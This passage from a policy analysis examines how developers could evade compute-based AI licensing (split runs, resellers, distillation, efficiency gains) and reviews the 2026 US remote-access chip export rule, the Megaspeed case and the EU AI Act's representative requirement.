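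10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

No provider reaches the threshold, so none has to ask for a licence. If the law licenses only providers, nobody has broken it.

### Adding up the pieces

Bank customers have also split transactions to avoid oversight. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim describe how customers responded by spreading their money over several accounts or days. This is known as structuring, and Congress made it a crime. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among cloud companies to avoid oversight.

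A similar offence would help, but somebody would first have to notice that the three contracts were for the same training run. Honest developers also use several providers, as OpenAI does, so prosecutors would then have to prove that the start-up split its run to avoid the check.

Each provider could add up its contracts with the same customer or owner. Egan and Heim think providers probably do something like this already, to catch people who open several accounts to get around the terms of service. Adding up contracts would catch a start-up that sent three subsidiaries to one provider, but the provider would miss any contracts it didn't know about.

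Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would make all three providers report the start-up. But a run of that size takes only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and costs about $14 million, so the authority would also receive reports about companies far from the frontier. The reports would achieve little if each went into a separate file, as happened with the suspicious opioid orders reported to the DEA.

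Kryś and colleagues think that training runs split across providers will be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, although Egan and Heim note that American officials have approved of companies sharing warnings about cyberattacks. Providers could instead report to the authority, which would use a central register to add up each customer's contracts without showing providers each other's customer lists.

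The table shows which rules would reveal that the start-up's whole run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule | Three subsidiaries use one provider | One company uses three providers | Three companies with a hidden common owner use three providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers check single contracts above 10²⁶ | No | No | No |
| Each provider adds up its contracts by owner | Yes | No | No |
| Providers report contracts above 10²⁵, but nobody adds them up | No | No | No |
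| Providers report contracts above 10²⁵ to a register that adds them up by owner | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody identifies the owner |

With a register, the lower threshold would apply only to reporting. A customer would need a licence only if its total passed 10²⁶.

The law would also have to set a period over which the register adds up contracts. If the register dropped contracts after three months, a developer could stay under the threshold by training in stages with one provider after another. If it never dropped them, a bank that ran finished models for long enough would eventually look like a frontier developer. One compromise would be to keep two years of contracts and ask any customer that passes the threshold what it used the chips for.

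### Training across several sites

Splitting a training run helps a developer only if machines in different places can train one model together. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, describes experiments in which one such method, DiLoCo, cut communication 500-fold with only a small loss of performance.

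Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which many people contribute machines without central control. Distributed training already works for leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, though neither company has published how far apart the data centres were.

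Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a much larger run, using 10 gigawatts of power at 23 American sites. The sites would need 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The network, including its equipment, would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and training would take at most 5% longer. A large company could therefore spread a frontier run over many sites, but it could hardly lay that much cable in secret.

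Smaller models need much less bandwidth between sites. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using connections that existing data centres could fairly easily obtain. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), eight loosely connected groups of chips matched the results of conventional training for models of up to 9 billion weights. In the tests with 5 billion weights, the groups needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

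The largest run over ordinary internet connections appears to be one that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. Their model has 72 billion weights and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. It performs about as well as a similarly sized model that Meta released in 2023. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight and token:

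6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold.

Splitting a training run across sites wastes some computing power. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5, and roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much as one. On that trend, three sites would need about 24% more, which would add $35 million to the start-up's $144 million bill. A developer that expects to gain $200 million from an unlicensed run could afford this. Google's newer results suggest that the loss may be smaller.

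The waste is a much bigger obstacle when training is split across very many small sites. Simulations in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggest that a rich developer could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP using only clusters too small to need registration, but that it would spend billions of dollars on a much worse model than that many operations normally produce. These figures extrapolate from far smaller experiments.

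Decentralised training also makes it harder to say who the developer is. Anyone with suitable chips could join the Covenant run without approval. But an organisation still chose the model's design and data and set up the system that scored each contribution, so a law could treat that organisation as the developer. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training system was fully decentralised in mid-2025, though some start-ups were trying to build one. If one of them succeeded, there might be nobody to license and no obvious way to stop the run.

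### The customer behind the customer

A provider can check its customer thoroughly and still not know who is using the chips. Suppose a trading company rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days. It has real offices and a clean record, and it says it will run finished models for its clients. It then sublets the whole cluster to the start-up, which isn't mentioned in any of the provider's documents, even though they are all genuine.

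Egan and Heim's customer check covers subletting, and they suggest that officials might search for signs of undisclosed resale. But the provider still depends largely on the trading company's honesty. A stronger rule would treat anyone who passes on large amounts of computing power as a compute provider. The trading company would then need its own licence and have to check the start-up's. If it rented 10,000 chips from each of three providers and combined them for the start-up, it would still be responsible for the total.

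An ownership check can identify a shell company as the start-up under another name, but it doesn't work against the trading company, which may share no owners with the start-up. The register therefore has to record who uses the chips as well as who owns the customer, and contracts should require resellers to supply this information.

Linked licences allow a similar trick. A licensed developer could rent chips, claiming they were for its own approved run, and let the start-up use them. The provider would check and find a valid licence. The law should forbid licence holders to lend their allowance, and the register should deduct the computing power rented under each contract from that allowance. A developer that lent its chips would then have less left for its own models.

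### When less computing power is enough

As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP will take this much after *t* years:

10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ

If the computation needed to match the original model falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after two years the start-up would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 3,300 chips instead of 30,000, and its bill would be $16 million instead of $144 million. If the computation falls by a factor of 6 each year, the start-up would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 830 chips and $4 million. In either case, it could rent everything openly from one provider.

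Nobody knows the rate precisely. Rahman's figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so after two years, training the model could take anything from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so the rate for a specific dangerous skill could be quite different.

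A legislature could lower the threshold every year, but the law would soon cover universities and ordinary businesses. If it left the threshold alone, unlicensed developers could legally train models as capable as those that first worried legislators. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer examination, with a procedure for updating it.

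Whether the licensing threshold should rise or fall over time depends on why the government wants licences. A government worried about a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, should lower the threshold as training a model with that ability takes less computing power. If the worry is that nobody knows what the newest models can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

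A compute provider can't solve this problem, because it can't tell an efficient training run from a wasteful one. But a developer can test its model for dangerous capabilities. The law could require every developer, however small, to report any it finds, though this would not help if the developer never looked.

### Starting from another company's model

A developer can also start with weights that another company has published. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the developer trains it further, the developer's computing provider sees only the extra computation.

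Suppose the start-up adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. If the law counts only the new training, the start-up is far below the threshold. If it counts the total, the start-up needs a licence, but so does a student who trains the same model for an afternoon. California's SB 1047 had a separate threshold for modified models, which Pistillo and colleagues give as 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. European Commission guidelines from 2025 set the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, which here would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up would fall below both thresholds.

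None of these thresholds measures how much danger the extra training adds. It makes more sense to act before the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The original developer's licence can require pre-release tests that assume others will train the model further.

Another shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its own bigger models. One with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the extra training took:

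6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 5,000 × 2) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 1/65,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold. The figure excludes the computing power used to train the bigger models and the original open model, but another developer could skip that training too.

Distillation can also use a competitor's model. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The company that runs the copied model is the best gatekeeper, because it can see when a customer sends an unusual number of queries. A licence could require it to identify its heaviest users and look for signs of copying. This wouldn't work for an open model, which a developer can run on its own machines and query as often as it likes.

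A threshold based on training also misses what models such as OpenAI's o1 gain from extra computing power during use, which Egan and Heim explicitly leave out of their scheme. A computing provider would see heavy use but could easily mistake it for demand for a popular chatbot. A developer's licence could instead require testing the model with as much computing time as a wealthy user could afford.

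### Gaps that a developer licence would close

Splitting and resale are loopholes only if the developer has no duties of its own. If the developer needs a licence for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, it needs one no matter how many providers it uses or whose name is on the contract. It could still try to hide an unlicensed run, but that would be a clear offence, which an employee who knew about the run could report.

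| Gap | If only the provider needs a licence | If the developer needs one too |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a run among providers | Lawful if every contract is below the threshold | An offence, but the authority still has to find it |
| Renting through a reseller | Often lawful for the start-up | An offence, but the authority still has to find it |
| More efficient training | Open | Still open, unless the law updates the threshold |
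| Further training of an open model | Open | Partly closed by tests before the original release |
| Distillation | Open | Partly closed if the copied model's owner watches for it |
| More computing power at the time of use | Open | Partly closed by tests, but only for models above the threshold |

The authority would still want a central register to find split runs even if it licensed developers. But no register of computing contracts could close the last four gaps, because a provider may have complete and accurate records of a run that is too small to need a licence.

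### Why the largest runs remain hard to hide

Most of these gaps help developers some way behind the frontier, because the largest runs still need an enormous number of chips. Rahman accepts that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it shows up in satellite images and electricity grid records. Spreading the chips over small sites would hide the buildings but require more chips in total, so a chip registry would be especially useful against this kind of evasion.

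Rahman also recommends inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not work, because developers could easily disguise it. A secret run over many sites would involve more people, and the longer it lasted, the more likely one of them would be to talk.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest conventional ones. The computing power used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers of decentralised runs could assemble enough chips this decade. The largest network it found would take about three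 and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can adopt the same methods and will still have far more chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests, however, that frontier runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Capabilities that now need a frontier run will also take less computation to reproduce. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, slightly less than the Covenant run used. If it falls by a factor of 1.8 each year, the model would take about 5 × 10²⁴, or roughly eleven Covenant runs.

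## Developers and data centres in other countries

A developer in another country may not need to split or disguise its training run, because the licensing law might not apply to it. If the United States licensed frontier developers, it could not make a company in Shenzhen with no American staff or assets submit a risk plan. It could still try to stop that company from using Nvidia's chips, which American export law covers even after they leave the country. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has restricted Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries' data centres.

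### Renting chips they could not buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to less capable chips and to 43 countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. The 2023 rules also required a licence for chips going anywhere else for an entity headquartered in China.

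Those rules did not mention renting. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. It therefore seemed that a Chinese company that could not import 1,000 H100s could rent them in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Renting to Chinese customers probably explains some of that demand and smuggling may explain some, but import totals don't show how much is due to each.

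In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Buyers in 18 allied countries could have used a broad exemption, and many other countries would have had national caps. Any single customer could have received 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without a licence, as Mondaq explains. That is about 1,700 H100s. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

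The US Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded its AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance to suppliers instead. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the Bureau told them to treat training a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A supplier that saw no such use could still conclude that an ordinary commercial rental of computing power was lawful.

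The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the January 2025 rule and restricts these rentals. Its main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations.

### What section 744.24 requires

Suppose a company in Japan is building a data centre with 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The company selling it the servers needs a licence if it knows that the site gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The 22 include China, Russia, Iran and some countries with hardly any AI industry, such as Haiti. The Bureau decides each application on its merits.

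The seller can't protect itself by not asking, because it has to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the seller is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt first. Being aware of a high probability of a forbidden use also counts as knowing.

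The checks also have to go beyond the customer's name. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. An Australian company's rentals may also count as Chinese if it trains models for a Chinese company or merely provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information from customers, who may have to ask their own customers.

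The rule adds up access across linked data centres, meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources and workloads as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by placing 400 chips in each of two linked buildings. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly settle whether the operator has to add the two amounts together.

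The licensing duty continues after the chips are delivered. If the Japanese company first rents its chips to a local bank and later switches to the Chinese developer, the Bureau treats the switch as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips don't move. The operator must apply for it, whether or not it took part in the original import. The same rule applies to American cloud companies' data centres abroad, because the section has no exception for them.

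Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then face "future export restrictions", even if they have applied. The rule doesn't define a significant volume for this purpose, but the 12 million threshold seems the most likely measure.

Commercial recommender systems, which only rank, filter or suggest products and content, are exempt. An example is the software that picks the next video on a social media site. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to the Bureau. The operator still has to rely largely on its customer to say what the chips are being used for.

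A second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of chips being diverted. Sending advanced chips to these countries now requires a licence, regardless of who will use them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among pre-approved companies. In the five countries, a recipient with an American headquarters or parent is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), these must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Over time, the reports could serve as a partial chip registry covering only American-owned companies in those five countries.

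### How much computing power the threshold allows

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

**TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation**

For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. TPP therefore avoids the 8-bit problem with California's threshold. The number of H100s at the limit is:

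12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 40% of peak speed, in 100 days those chips would perform:

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1/40 of the 10²⁶ threshold used for frontier models, but enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, which was among the best open models when released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 758 H100s could perform in a little over four months.

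The limit is also less than half of what the January 2025 rule would have let each customer import every year without a licence. The 758 chips would need only about 1 megawatt, whereas in its May 2025 guidance the Bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. National Law Review calculates that four racks of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough to exceed the threshold. Satellite images won't reveal four racks, so enforcing the rule depends almost entirely on contracts and customer checks.

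The threshold measures a rate, so how long the chips are used doesn't affect whether a licence is needed. A Chinese bank that wants 800 H100s for a weekend needs the same licence as a developer that wants them for a year. A developer with 750 chips could run them for a year without a licence and perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The table applies section 744.24 to some invented cases, assuming the supplier knows the facts.

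| Who rents the H100s, and where | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese developer rents 700 at one site in Japan | No, this is about 11.1 million TPP |
| The same developer rents 400 at each of two linked sites in Japan | Yes, together they come to about 12.7 million TPP |
| A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 1,000 in Norway | Yes, because of its parent |
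| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 in Japan only to recommend products | No, if the exporter files a report |
| A Chinese developer rents 30,000 in Texas | No, because the chips have not left the United States |
| A British start-up rents 30,000 in London and does no safety tests | No |

The Texas case is the strangest result. National Law Review points out that the section covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to a data centre in the United States. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made American cloud companies identify a Chinese developer renting from them, but it never took effect. An American provider can refuse such a customer, and the government can watch a site in Texas more easily than one in Johor. Even so, a rule meant to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese developers should probably cover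 the United States, which has more of it than any other country.

### Is the rule lawful?

The 2018 statute behind American export controls covers goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argue that the rule seems to go further and regulate a service, which the Bureau had long said it did not control. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. That support raises the question of whether the Bureau already had this power when it issued the rule.

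The government's case looks stronger for new shipments than for chips already installed. Export licences have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods, so a condition on who may use a new server is a fairly small extension of that practice. But when an operator changes customers, the chips stay in place and in the operator's possession, so calling the change a "transfer" strains the word. A court could accept the duty on sellers and reject at least part of the duty on operators.

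Getting a case to court may be difficult because the 2018 statute exempts export rules from the usual route to judicial review. The statute also exempts them from the usual public consultation, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the department relied on it to act without prior notice and comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must obey the rule in the meantime.

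The other dispute is over whether the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China already covered some rentals. The Bureau says in the new rule's introduction that it did, if a Chinese company bought the chips through someone else, or was the only or main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 2,000 H100s without a licence in 2024 so that it could rent 1,200 to a Chinese developer. The developer would have 60% of the computing power, so on this reading the sale would have needed a licence. If the developer rented only 800, the 2023 control would not apply, but the new one would, because 800 H100s exceed 12 million TPP.

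The Bureau tells companies that broke the 2023 control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that such rentals had been illegal since 2023 without anyone noticing. Wiley Rein says that before the new rule, export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access.

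The Bureau's positions can be reconciled, because the 2009 advice concerned the company that provides the computing service, while the 2023 control concerned the company that ships the chips. A company could lawfully provide a service using chips that another company had unlawfully exported. But if the Bureau already believed this in May 2025, it is odd that its guidance treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign instead of saying that sellers needed a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main user.

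The answer matters beyond this rule, because compute providers that expect an authority to reinterpret its own advice later may turn away lawful customers.

### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Even half of that money would have bought about 77,000 H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, around 100 times the number that now triggers section 744.24.

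Restricted Nvidia chips allegedly went to China or to other unauthorised users through Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies this and says it has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), American officials opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. That investigation and one in Singapore were still open in late November 2026.

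On 23 November the Bureau added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive anything covered by American export law. The Bureau will normally refuse such a licence. It listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting chips. The Bureau did not say that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, and no court had found one.

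The government was slow even on the most favourable account. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the listing, and a developer could have completed several 100-day training runs while officials investigated. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

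The listing may also have a gap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) that the Bureau failed to apply a special provision covering foreign-made products, so Megaspeed could still buy chips made abroad, as most of Nvidia's are. He called the listing's effect "ZERO". That is probably too strong, because a separate worldwide rule already brings many advanced foreign-made chips under American law, and sending those to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand now needs a licence anyway.

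Section 744.24 would have made Megaspeed's suppliers ask who its customers were. This helps against a careless data centre operator, but one willing to smuggle chips would also be willing to give false answers. The licence for the five countries is a better safeguard in that case, because an official sees the deal before the chips leave. Nvidia now also requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. A location check can show that a chip has moved from Johor to Shanghai, but it can't show who is renting a chip that stays in Johor.

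The Bureau of Industry and Security may not be eager to enforce the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it. The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, but those are broad measures to use against Singapore over the conduct of one company.

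Congress could settle some of these arguments. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would put a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. The original version of the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. House leaders of both parties supported adding some restrictions, but the final text was not settled at the start of December. A statutory ban would largely end the dispute over whether the Bureau can restrict remote access in future, but not the dispute over rentals since 2023.

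### Europe's representative, and what neither law covers

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever their computers are. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering such a model. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps the documentation for ten years and gives it to the EU's AI Office on request. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

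Requiring a representative gives officials someone to contact, and for the largest models the requirement comes with duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. But the representative may be a small consultancy with no control over the developer, and it can't halt a training run as a compute provider can. The pressure to comply comes from the size of the European market and from fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer that does not want European customers can ignore the requirements.

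If a Chinese company trains a large model on Huawei chips and sells a chatbot in France, Europe can demand its safety documentation, but section 744.24 does not affect the company because it rents no American chips. Another Chinese company might want to rent 10,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for its own share trading. Its supplier would need an American licence, but the company would not need a European representative because it would not offer the model to anyone else.

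The American rule controls who gets computing power but sets no standards for training models safely. The start-up in London needs no licence under section 744.24 because it is British, and it does not have to provide a risk plan. A Chinese developer needs a licence even if it has an excellent safety record. The Bureau could attach safety conditions to a licence, but the stated reason for the rule is that foreign governments might use AI for weapons, spying and disinformation, not that a developer might lose control of its model.

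Rules on who can get chips can also change with foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. By May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200. If Tencent's chips were H200s, which have the same total processing performance as H100s, Tencent had permission to buy almost 200 times as many chips as it may now rent at one site abroad without a licence.

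Sellers already have to find out who will use the chips and who owns that company. A government could build on these checks to enforce a safety law, by making sellers also ask whether the developer holds a licence from a regulator the government trusts. American insurance brokers similarly confirm that a foreign insurer is on an approved list. Until other countries license frontier training, foreign developers would have to apply directly to the American authority and open their records to it. A British start-up that wants 30,000 H100s would probably agree to that, but a Chinese developer that expects a refusal whatever its safety record has little reason to apply and could use Huawei's chips instead.
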